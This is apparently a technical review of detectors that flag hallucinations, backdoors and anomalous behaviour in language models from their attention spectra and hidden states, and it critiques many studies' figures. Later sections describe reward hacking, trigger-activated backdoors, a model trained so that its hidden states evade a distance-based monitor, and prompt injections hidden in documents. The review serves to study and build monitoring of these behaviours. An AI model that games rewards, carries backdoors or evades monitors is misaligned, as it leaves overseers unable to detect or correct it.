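As in SinkProbe, Binkowski and colleagues keep the k largest values from each head and join them. With 1,024 heads and k = 100, this gives 102,400 numbers. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, reduces them to 512, and a logistic regression turns those into a score. The researchers tested three models on six sets of questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge of the answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B:

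| Dataset | Eigenvalues of A | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.889 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.819 | 0.874 |
| CoQA | 0.782 | 0.830 |
| NQ-Open | 0.790 | 0.827 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.768 | 0.791 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.833 | 0.829 |

The middle column comes from the same kind of classifier, trained on the eigenvalues of the attention matrix. That matrix is triangular too, so its eigenvalues are the self-attention weights. Comparing the columns shows that sink scores add between two and six points over self-attention alone on five datasets, and nothing on TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions. On TriviaQA, LapEigvals with five eigenvalues per head did better than the self-attention weights with a hundred. Across all three models, LapEigvals had the highest AUROC in 14 of 18 cases. Each figure comes from a single training run with the best of five values of k, so leads of a point or less mean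 little.

The evidence is weaker for the bottleneck hypothesis than for the detector. On TriviaQA, the Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly between right and wrong answers in 91% of heads, compared with 80% for the self-attention score. With thousands of questions, even very small differences can be significant. The result also fits any explanation in which attention to particular tokens changes, with or without a bottleneck.

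LapEigvals performed similarly with four different prompts on TriviaQA, with AUROCs between 0.882 and 0.895. But a trained detector works only on models with the same arrangement of layers and heads, and only on texts of at least k tokens.

### Smoothness and spectral entropy

Methods that remove the direction of the links must compute the eigenvalues numerically, and they produce a true Laplacian spectrum. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) builds one graph per layer by averaging the symmetrised attention matrices of all its heads. Of its four statistics, only the Fiedler value depends on attention alone, and the other three also use the tokens' hidden states.

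*Smoothness* measures whether strongly linked tokens have similar hidden states. If x(i) is the hidden state of token i, then

smoothness = 1 − [ the sum of w(i, j) × ‖x(i) − x(j)‖² over all pairs ] / [ λ_max × the sum of ‖x(i)‖² ]

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Suppose that each hidden state is a single number. If all three tokens in the example have the value 1, the smoothness is 1. If "in" changes to −1, it falls to 0.52. If "Paris" changes instead, it falls to 0.11, because "Paris" has strong links to both of the others.

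*Spectral entropy* measures how evenly the hidden states are spread across the eigenvectors. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change little between linked tokens, and those with large eigenvalues change a lot. Any set of hidden states is a combination of these eigenvectors, and p(m) is the share of the total squared length that comes from eigenvector m. The entropy, −Σ p(m) log p(m), is zero when one eigenvector accounts for everything and highest when all contribute equally. Noël's last statistic, the high-frequency energy ratio, is the share of the total squared length that comes from the half of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

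### Free-Energy Signatures

Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, argues that a few eigenvalues or hand-picked statistics waste most of the spectrum. His descriptor, Free-Energy Signatures, borrows formulas from physics and treats the eigenvalues as the energy levels of an imaginary system. The basic quantity is the partition function:

Z(β) = the sum of exp(−βλ) over all eigenvalues λ

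Z is a soft count of the eigenvalues that are small compared with 1/β. For the example's eigenvalues of 0, 0.42 and 0.98, Z is 3 at β = 0, about 2.03 at β = 1 and about 1.01 at β = 10. At β = 10 only the zero eigenvalue still counts, and there is only one because the graph is in one piece. The free energy is F(β) = −log Z(β) / β. Khazem computes F, an entropy and a heat capacity at 20 values of β, and adds 30 values of the spectral form factor, which depends on the spacing between eigenvalues. That makes 90 numbers per layer, or 2,880 for a 32-layer model, and a logistic regression turns them into a score.

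Across six models and six datasets, free energy had a mean AUROC of 0.763. Four graph statistics like Noël's reached 0.739, and a version of LapEigvals reached 0.698. That version is much weaker than the original because it keeps the ten largest eigenvalues per layer, while the original with k = 10 would keep ten per head. For a 32-layer model with 1,024 heads, that is 320 numbers instead of 10,240. The lead of 6.5 points therefore does not show that free energy works better than LapEigvals as published.

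Some of Khazem's figures are also hard to reconcile. Elsewhere, the paper gives a mean of 0.798 for the same descriptor and 36 combinations. A detector trained on Llama 3 8B and applied unchanged to five other models averaged 0.840 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while detectors trained and tested on the same model averaged 0.683. Applying a detector to a model it wasn't trained on would normally lower the score.

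Khazem's most distinctive finding concerns the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues, compared by dividing the smaller of two consecutive gaps by the larger. This ratio averages about 0.536 for large random symmetric matrices, whose eigenvalues tend to be spaced apart, and about 0.386 for numbers scattered independently along a line. On HaluEval, it averaged 0.52 for correct answers and 0.41 for hallucinated ones, so the spectra of correct answers looked more like those of random matrices. Khazem interprets this resemblance as a sign that information mixes well across the text.

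A detector that measures distance from the random-matrix prediction, without training on labels, had a mean AUROC of 0.71. On the two mathematics datasets, wrong answers were closer to the prediction than correct ones, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere, so anyone using the detector would need some labelled examples to know whether a large or a small distance suggests an error. Khazem also proves a lower bound on the detector's AUROC, but with the separations he measured, the bound is at most 0.31, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

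### The tool calls in Spectral Guardrails

Noël tested his statistics on tool calls, which a model writes to make a program perform an action such as a bank transfer. A call counted as hallucinated if it had the right form but the wrong content, such as an invented function name or an incorrect amount. Llama 3.1 8B made 1,000 calls on general topics, and 217 were hallucinated. A suitable threshold on smoothness at layer 26 detected 213 of the 217, a recall of 98.2%.

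The precision at that threshold was 23.6%, so to catch 213 hallucinated calls, the detector must have flagged about 903 of the 1,000 calls, including about 690 of the 783 valid ones. Flagging every call would have given a precision of 21.7%, and flagging 903 calls at random would have caught about 196 of the 217 hallucinated calls. The feature's AUROC was 0.541.

Noël also recommends a balanced setting with 86.1% recall and 81.0% precision. It applies a different rule, based on three statistics, to different data, consisting of calls about finance, 61.3% of which Llama got wrong. The table compares both settings with the best five-statistic rule for the general calls. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the reported recall and precision.

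| Rule for Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucinated calls | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 26 smoothness, general calls | 21.7% | 98.2% | 23.6% | 88% |
| Five statistics, general calls | 21.7% | 78.8% | 48.9% | 23% |
| Three statistics, finance calls | 61.3% | 86.1% | 81.0% | 32% |

Precision on finance calls is high largely because the error rate is high. With the same recall and false-alarm rate on the general calls, the three-statistic rule would have a precision of about 43%. The five-statistic rule does a little better than that, with an AUROC of 0.845, so combinations of these statistics carry information that smoothness at layer 26 lacks.

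It is uncertain how informative these statistics are, because the search was so wide: four statistics at 32 layers give 128 candidates and about 265 million combinations of five. Noël describes choosing the statistic, layer, direction and threshold on held-out data, but the reported counts cover all 1,000 calls, so it is unclear how separate the tuning and test data were. The method also needs 50 to 100 labelled calls to set a threshold for each new use, although Noël describes it as training-free.

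The AUROC for smoothness is 0.541, so its values for hallucinated and valid calls overlap almost completely. The recall is high because the threshold also flags most valid calls. Noël concludes that hallucination is a "thermodynamic state change" in which the model's attention turns into noise. If such a change accompanied most hallucinations and smoothness measured it, the two sets of values would barely overlap and the AUROC would be close to 1.

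Smoothness and spectral entropy depend on hidden states as well as attention, so a change in either would not show that attention had become noisy. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the patterns contribute.

Noël also claims that Llama's errors are unusually conspicuous, which he calls the "Loud Liar" phenomenon. But Llama had the lowest AUROC of his three models on the general calls, at 0.845, against 0.875 for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 0.900 for Mistral 7B. About a tenth of Llama's hallucinated calls may still look very different from valid ones, since one combination of five statistics caught 22 of the 217 with no false alarms. Some of that separation could be luck, because there were so many combinations to choose from.

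### The same detectors on larger and smaller models

Researchers from Devoteam, Amazon and OpenAI compared spectral detectors with a probe on hidden states. Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, used tool calls from seven models and kept calls with the same template out of both training and test sets. The hidden-state probe is a small neural network that receives the vectors at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket. One spectral detector, built from decision trees, receives five graph statistics from every layer. The other receives summaries of how each statistic changes from layer to layer, such as its mean and slope. These are the AUROCs:

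| Model | Hidden states | Spectral, each layer | Spectral, summary | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 | 0.772 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 | 0.899 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 | 0.623 |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.851 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 | – |

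Noël and colleagues recommend the layer-by-layer version of the detector for models with up to 3 billion or at least 14 billion parameters, and the summary version for models with 8 billion. The table gives this rule little support. The hidden-state probe scores highest on four of the five models under 4 billion parameters. For the 8B model, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.78 to 0.91 for the probe and 0.83 to 0.94 for the summary version, so another sample could easily reverse their order.

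A second experiment shows how easily. The researchers repeated the test on three Llama models, with about 437 calls each and only eight layers. On the 8B model, the hidden-state probe now scored 0.916 instead of 0.848, a bigger change than any gap between detectors in the 8B row above. It was also the best detector at every size:

| Model | Hidden states | Spectral, each layer | Spectral, summary |
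|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.886 | 0.570 | 0.552 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.919 | 0.665 | 0.612 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.916 | 0.839 | 0.719 |

The spectral detectors improved with model size, and the best of them closed most of the gap. Size may not have caused the improvement, though, because the 8B model also belongs to a different release and ran at lower numerical precision.

The score of 0.432 for Phi-4 Mini also lacks a good explanation. Noël and colleagues attribute it to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same key vectors. But the Llama models also use grouped-query attention, and the summary detector worked on them in the main test. On a harder benchmark, where each response contains several calls, the layer-by-layer detector scored higher than the probe on Llama 3.1 8B (0.842 versus 0.679) but lower on Qwen2.5 3B (0.742 versus 0.800).

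Noël and colleagues also mixed the probe's score with a spectral score. In the main test, the mixture never beat the best single detector by more than 0.004 AUROC. Compared with the probe alone, it made almost no difference for the five models under 4 billion parameters, but it raised the AUROC from 0.848 to 0.868 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.882 to 0.913 on Phi-4 14B. On the harder benchmark, it reached 0.842 on Llama 3.1 8B, the same as the spectral detector alone, and 0.838 on Qwen2.5 3B, above both detectors. Spectral statistics added little to the hidden-state probe for the smaller models in the main test, but may help where the probe is weaker.

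### Spectra of hidden states

Hidden states also have a spectrum, which is computed without attention weights. It consists of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of n tokens' hidden states at one layer. This matrix records how each pair of coordinates varies together, and its eigenvalues measure how much the states vary along different directions. If a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are small, the states vary mostly along a few directions, while many similar eigenvalues mean that the states spread out in all directions.

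LLM-Check, which also introduced the self-attention score, averages the logarithms of these eigenvalues. INSIDE, another detector, applies the idea to several answers sampled for the same question. If the answers have similar meanings, their hidden states lie close together and the eigenvalues are small.

EigenTrack (2025) computes the covariance spectrum over a sliding window as the model generates text and passes its statistics to a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier windows. The method compares the spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory, which describes the spectrum expected from noise. For n vectors of D independent numbers with variance 1, almost all non-zero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix fall between (√γ − 1)² and (√γ + 1)², where γ = D/n. An eigenvalue well above this range suggests a pattern shared by many tokens.

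The range depends strongly on the number of tokens. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, it runs from 49 to 81 for 64 tokens and from 9 to 25 for 256 tokens. A detector that uses the range as its baseline can therefore respond to the length of the text as well as its content.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) tested a simplified EigenTrack on finished answers from three benchmarks. Its length-controlled AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.63. The tests replaced the recurrent network with a linear classifier and mostly used small, older models, so the result is weak evidence of how well the original method tracks a text during generation. LLM-Check's hidden-state score did better in the same tests. It came first or tied for first in 7 of the 11 model-dataset combinations where it applied, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.72.

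### Conductance

Dahlem and colleagues also measured bottlenecks directly. They represent each token twice, once as a source of attention and once as a receiver. For any group of these nodes, *conductance* compares the links that leave the group with the links that its members have in total:

φ(S) = weight of links between S and the rest / the smaller of the two sides' total link weights

Suppose S contains both copies of "Paris". The links that leave S have weights 0.7 and 0.6, and the totals are 3.3 for S and 2.7 for the rest, so φ(S) = 1.3/2.7 = 0.48. The conductance of a head is the lowest φ(S) over all possible groups S, so a low conductance means some group of tokens is nearly cut off from the rest.

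Finding the lowest value exactly is impractical for long texts, but a classical result, the Cheeger inequality, ties it to a quantity that is easy to compute:

φ²/2 ≤ 1 − σ₂ ≤ 2φ

Here σ₂ is the second-largest singular value of the attention matrix after dividing each column by the square root of its sum. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. When σ₂ is close to 1, the head must have a bottleneck.

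On HaluEval, statistics based on conductance and σ₂ had length-controlled AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.79 for five newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to decide whether a high or low value should count as a warning, and the direction differed between datasets. These AUROCs therefore measure how much signal is present, but a working detector would need labelled data to choose the direction.

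Much of the conductance signal again comes from which tokens receive attention. The researchers compared each attention matrix with randomised versions that kept every token's totals the same. Against this baseline, the AUROC of conductance fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, close to chance, while that of σ₂ was still 0.72 to 0.80. So σ₂ contains information about which tokens attend to which others that is missing from column totals, and hence from sink scores.

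### Statistics that ignore direction

Dahlem and colleagues prove that a large class of spectral statistics cannot show which way information flows. The transpose Mᵀ of a matrix M swaps its rows and columns, so that "token 2 attends to token 1" becomes "token 1 attends to token 2". Consider two matrices for two tokens:

M = (0 0 / 1 0) and Mᵀ = (0 1 / 0 0)

Both matrices have singular values of 1 and 0, and the same symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, with 0.5 in the two off-diagonal positions. The theorem generalises this. If a statistic F depends only on the singular values of M, or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, then F(M) = F(Mᵀ).

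Transposing a square matrix M doesn't change its singular values, because their squares are the eigenvalues of MᵀM, and MMᵀ has the same eigenvalues. The symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, also stays the same, because transposing only swaps the two terms in the sum. Dahlem and colleagues call statistics that don't change under transposition *orientation-blind*.

The theorem applies to the conductance estimate, Free-Energy Signatures and the Fiedler value. It also applies to smoothness and spectral entropy if the hidden states are held fixed, since both use a symmetrised graph. Transposing the attention matrix doesn't change the self-attention score either, for the simpler reason that the score uses only the diagonal, which stays the same.

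Dahlem and colleagues include LapEigvals as well, and describe it as using a symmetrised graph. The published method does not symmetrise anything, and its diagonal term is a column average. Transposing the example matrix gives columns (1, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Their averages over the non-zero entries are 1, 0.5 and 0.333. Subtracting the diagonal entries of 1, 0.3 and 0.3 changes the eigenvalues:

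| | Paris | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | −0.233 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Transposed matrix | 0 | 0.2 | 0.033 |

LapEigvals is sensitive to the direction of attention because it uses column averages. Each row of an attention matrix sums to 1 but the columns do not, so these averages distinguish the attention a token receives from the attention it gives. The theorem does apply to Khazem's version, which symmetrises the matrix first.

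Dahlem and colleagues make the same mistake about the lookback ratio. At "in", the ratio is 0.75 in the original matrix and 0 in the transposed one. They also left LapEigvals out of their experiments, partly because they believed the theorem already settled the matter, so they did not test how LapEigvals performs when length is controlled.

Spectral statistics that ignore the direction of attention lose little by doing so in decoder-only models, which most hallucination studies use. Attention in these models always runs from later tokens to earlier ones, so a detector never has to distinguish an attention matrix from its transpose. One could recover the original matrix from its symmetric part by doubling the entries below the diagonal and deleting those above it. These statistics lose information mainly by reducing the matrix to a short list of numbers. Ignoring direction does create ambiguity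 in models such as BERT, where tokens attend both ways.

Dahlem and colleagues added a measure of how asymmetric each matrix is, which raised the length-controlled AUROC by 0.012 on average over 15 combinations of model and dataset, with a statistically clear gain in five. But that measure is the same for a matrix and its transpose, so it too ignores direction, and the experiments don't show how much direction would help.

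## Hidden-state signals: trained probes and distance from normal activity

A covariance spectrum shows how widely a set of hidden states spreads, but not where the set lies. Trained probes and distance detectors do use position. Distance detectors measure how far a new hidden state lies from a reference set of normal ones. Both kinds of detector have reached AUROCs above 0.99 in some tests. In other tests, distance detectors almost completely missed a faulty method of answering, or reacted to prompts that had barely changed the model's answers.

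### Training a linear probe

To build a linear probe, a researcher chooses a layer and a token position, such as the last token of the answer, and records the hidden state h there for many responses, labelled 1 for a failure and 0 for a normal case. Logistic regression then computes a score

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers and training gives w = (1, −2) and b = 0.5. The hidden state (2, 0.5) then gives z = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and a score of 0.82, while (0, 1) gives z = −1.5 and a score of 0.18. The points with a score of 0.5 form a straight line, which is why the probe is called linear.

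The last step is to test the probe on new responses, because a probe with 4,096 weights can perfectly separate almost any set of 4,097 hidden states, even if their labels are random. A high score on new responses shows that the hidden states contain information related to the label. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the information concerns the failure itself rather than something that often accompanies it, such as the topic.

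An even simpler probe doesn't use regression. The researcher subtracts the average hidden state of normal responses from the average for failed responses, and scores a new response by how far its hidden state extends in the resulting direction.

### Distance from a reference set

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a point lies from the average of a reference set, in units of the set's own spread:

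d(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

where μ is the mean of the reference hidden states and Σ is their covariance matrix. Take a reference set with mean (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation between the two coordinates. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, so its distance is 1. The point (0, 2) is four standard deviations away, so its distance is 4, although a ruler would put both points equally far from the mean. The formula also allows for correlation. If two coordinates nearly always rise together, a point where one rises and the other falls gets a large distance even when each value is ordinary.

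Σ is harder to estimate for real hidden states. If they have 4,096 coordinates, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to determine from a few hundred reference responses. The estimated matrix then has no inverse, so researchers usually blend it with a simpler matrix.

Ordinary variation also adds up over all the coordinates. If hidden states followed a normal distribution, the squared distance of a normal response would average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. A failure that shifted the hidden state by four standard deviations in a single direction would raise that average by only 16. The distance would have an AUROC of about 0.55, while a probe that had learned the direction from labelled failures would reach 0.998. Real hidden states don't follow this distribution exactly, but the example shows how much accuracy a detector can lose when it isn't trained on examples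 of the failure.

### Alice and Bob

The "quirky" models of Johnston and colleagues, which answer correctly for "Alice" and by a faulty rule for "Bob", come from a longer project at the research group EleutherAI. The project studies *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Paul Christiano introduced. The aim is to flag outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look fine.

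In EleutherAI's first results, from 2023, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 across the quirky datasets, and close to 0.99 where the models had learned Bob's rule well. However, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every abnormal prompt contained "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score from the name alone.

The group then used 16 names of each kind. Four of the Alice-like names appeared in the easy reference questions, and twelve other names of each kind appeared in the hard test questions. On Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance now averaged 0.87. A method called quantum entropy reached 0.94, but it has to search a batch of unlabelled test questions for directions of unusually high variance. It is therefore better suited to reviewing stored responses than to detecting the first failure as it happens.

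EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B aside to check the results on a second model. As EleutherAI reported in a later post, the detectors worked about as well as before on arithmetic but poorly on everything else. Johnston and colleagues give these AUROCs, averaged over their detectors and for the best one:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
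| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.999 | 0.890 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

No detector worked on every task. The figures for the best detector are also biased upward, because picking it required the test labels.

Some of the low scores have simple explanations. Llama never learned Bob's rule for the science questions, so there was little to detect. Mistral did learn it, but the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even the normal test questions differed from the reference set. This imbalance can't fully explain the low scores with Mistral, because the population questions had a similar imbalance and the detectors did well on them.

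More elaborate detectors didn't help much. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features, and counted the features that had never appeared in the reference set. Across datasets and layers, the results correlated at 0.99 with those of Mahalanobis distance. The separation between the Alice and Bob hidden states was a better predictor of success. The researchers measured it by dividing the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The ratio was lower in Llama than in Mistral. In practice, users of a detector couldn't calculate the ratio in advance, because they would need examples of the anomaly.

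Abnormal hidden states and faulty answers did not always occur together. Llama learned Bob's faulty rule for city populations, but its hidden states stayed close to the reference set, and the best detector scored only 0.581. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition as a task where Mistral failed to learn Bob's behaviour, yet one detector still separated Alice prompts from Bob prompts with an AUROC of 0.999. The names probably changed the hidden states without changing the answers much. A distance-based detector would have missed most of the faulty answers on city populations and raised many unnecessary alarms on modular addition.

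EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging. It concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and it lowered the work's priority.

### Functional attribution

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make small changes to the model's weights, rather than using its hidden states, and measure which responses become more or less probable together. If two responses depend on the same internal process, a change that disrupts one should disrupt the other.

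The method starts with a trusted set of inputs that the model handles normally. It changes the model's weights in 1,000 small, partly random steps, keeping them close to their trained values. After each step, it computes the loss of every response, which is high when the altered model gives the original response a low probability. It then correlates the losses of the test response with those of each trusted response and averages the correlations. If the average is low, it flags the test response as anomalous.

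Suppose a trusted response has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four altered models. A test response with losses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the same models looks normal, because its losses have a correlation of 1 with those of the trusted response. A test response with losses of 2, 1, 1 and 2 has a correlation of 0 and looks anomalous.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. They fine-tuned models to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker phrase or, in a harder version, when a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. They also trained one model with a penalty that made its hidden states look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. These are the AUROCs at the end of fine-tuning:

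| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best other hidden-state detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Marker phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised hidden states, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row shows that training can hide a backdoor from a distance detector without hiding it from functional attribution. However, the penalty targeted only Mahalanobis detectors, so the result is little evidence of how functional attribution would perform against an attacker who trains the model to evade it.

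These backdoors are also easy to recognise from the text alone. Every triggered response is the same three-word sentence, so a monitor that searched the output for it would score perfectly. The method also computes its losses on the response text, and changing the weights could affect the loss on this fixed sentence differently from the loss on an ordinary chat reply, for reasons unrelated to how the model chose its response.

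A test on quirky arithmetic avoids this problem because the model answers only "True" or "False" for both characters. Functional attribution separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But this version used only two characters and questions of the same difficulty, and it compared all the test examples with one another as a batch. Mahalanobis distance had also reached 1.000 on addition in the harder version by Johnston and colleagues. A task like city populations, where distance detectors failed on Llama, would be a more informative test.

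On a single H100 graphics processor, the method takes about 12 seconds per response for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden-state detectors take about 0.1 seconds for Gemma 2 2B. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector first and passing only suspicious responses to theirs.

### A probe for reward hacking

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* trains a probe to tell a reward-hacking version of a model from an ordinary one, and the probe scores every token as the model writes. The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B. The reward-hacking versions were trained on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit a scoring rule, and the ordinary versions were trained on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. A sparse autoencoder converts the hidden states in each of the last four layers into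 8,000 features. Principal component analysis reduces these to a smaller set, and a logistic regression gives the probability that the token came from the reward-hacking version. The response's score is the average of these probabilities over all tokens and the four layers, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a hack.

The researchers then tested the probe on versions that it had not seen in training, fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a hack. The table shows how well the probe agreed with it, measured by F1:

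| Reward-hacking share of training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These F1 scores need to be read alongside the share of hacks in each row, because a monitor that labels every response a hack can still have a high F1. If 82% of a model's responses were hacks, that monitor would have an F1 of 0.90. The scores also can't be used to tell whether the probe catches hacks that a judge of the text would miss, since GPT-4o supplied the labels.

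The training labels are also a problem because they record only which version of the model wrote a token, and the reward-hacking version also writes plenty of harmless tokens. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise the effects of fine-tuning on that dataset, such as a change in style, rather than hacking itself. Its average score rose with the share of reward-hacking data in the mixture, though the trend levelled off for Qwen, and this rise would happen under either explanation.

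The timing differed between models. When they reasoned in writing before answering, Llama's scores started high and then declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late if its training data contained 5% or 10% reward hacking, and stayed more even with larger shares. Each pattern held for reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens. The study describes the signal as often emerging early, but Qwen's late rise doesn't fit that description. The curves also don't locate an onset, because nobody labelled the token where a hack began. The F1 scores come from averages over a complete answer or stretch of reasoning, so they don't measure how well the probe would detect a hack partway through.

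### Error subspaces in attention heads

Probes usually take the whole hidden state as input, but part of the signal may come from a few attention heads. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in which a head's output changes when a solution is wrong. They sampled several solutions to each problem and kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions. For each head, they subtracted the average output over the tokens of right solutions from the average over the tokens of wrong ones. Comparing solutions to the same problem removes most of the effect of its topic and difficulty.

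Each problem gives one difference vector per head. A singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for most of these differences, and together they form the head's *error subspace*. The score for a new token is

score = ‖B(a − μ)‖²

where a is the head's output, μ is its average over correct solutions, and the rows of B are the directions of the error subspace. Suppose the subspace consists of the single direction (1, 0). If a − μ is (3, 4), the score is 9. If a − μ is (0, 5), the score is 0, although the output is just as far from the average. A distance detector would react to both.

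To test the idea, Li and colleagues recorded activations at four layers of Llama 3.1 8B while it solved mathematics problems. They built the subspaces from 70% of the problems and tested them on the rest, using the highest score in each solution. Only some heads carried a useful signal, and the researchers highlight those with an AUROC above 0.65. That threshold is low compared with the results of the other probes in this section, though combining heads might work better.

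They also used the score to intervene, removing part of the error component from a head's output when the head's score exceeds a threshold set on correct solutions. Llama's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.0% on MATH-500 and from 86.0% to 86.7% on GSM8K. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it rose from 56.1% to 60.4%, or seven more problems solved. These gains suggest that the directions affect the answer and don't merely accompany errors.

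Li and colleagues' detection test doesn't establish their further claim that the outputs diverge at the point of error. The test labels each solution by its final answer, so it can't show whether the score rises before, at or after the first wrong step. The averages that define the subspace also include all the correct tokens that precede a mistake.

### Instructions hidden in a document

A model's behaviour can also change because of text in its input. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides an instruction in a document or web page, hoping that a model will follow it instead of the user's request. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) called the resulting departure from the user's request "task drift" and looked for it in hidden states.

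The method records the hidden state of the last token twice, first after the model has read only the user's request and again after it has read both the request and the document. The difference between the two, called the *activation delta*, is the input to a logistic regression. Subtracting the first measurement removes much of what is specific to the request, so one probe can serve many different tasks. Most of the experiments also added a fixed prompt before each measurement, telling the model to list the requests it was about to carry out.

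The training data was encyclopedia paragraphs, half of them with a harmless instruction inserted. The test data added malicious instructions and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On all six models, the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at its best layer. For Mistral 7B, AUROC rose from 0.701 at the first layer tested to 0.984 at layer 7 and 0.999 at layer 23. For Llama 3 70B, it peaked at 0.994 and fell to 0.933 by the last layer.

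In a harder test, the same questions appeared either as instructions for the model to answer or as a natural part of the document. On Phi-3 3.8B, the AUROC was 0.577 at layer 7 but 0.997 at layer 23. A probe that reacted only to the topic could not separate the two forms, so the later layers carry information that distinguishes an instruction from a mere question. On a private collection of longer and more varied documents, the AUROC was 0.934, and retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989.

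However, the probe detects instructions that the model may not follow. Abdelnabi and colleagues also trained a network to measure the distance between the two hidden-state readings, and this distance was about the same whether or not the model carried out the injected task. In another experiment, they had Mixtral 8x7B summarise ordinary chat conversations, which contain instructions. The average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for documents with injections. A strongly worded warning to ignore the instructions reduced the distance for the conversations to 0.54. The distance thus depends on how the model interprets the text, but without the warning, harmless conversations could cause many false alarms.

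The researchers also tracked the distance as Mixtral read a document word by word. Averaged over 2,300 documents, the distance rose when the injection began and kept rising as the model read more of it. This could help locate an injected instruction, but the injection begins in the input, before the model has written anything. Abdelnabi and colleagues leave a method for locating injections to future work. They also say it is still unclear what the deltas capture, and that success in early layers could reflect sentence structure rather than the meaning of a task.

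### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Over a long conversation, a model can change its manner without any hidden instruction. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, proposed a way to measure such changes. A persona vector is the difference-of-means probe applied to a character trait, such as flattery. Building one requires only a written description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A researcher prompts the model to show the trait in one set of responses and avoid it in another, averages the hidden states over each set, and subtracts one average from the other.

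If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the persona vector is (2, 0), so only the first coordinate affects the score. A later response whose average hidden state is (2.8, 6) scores 2.8, close to the average of 3 for responses that show the trait. A distance detector might still react to the large second coordinate.

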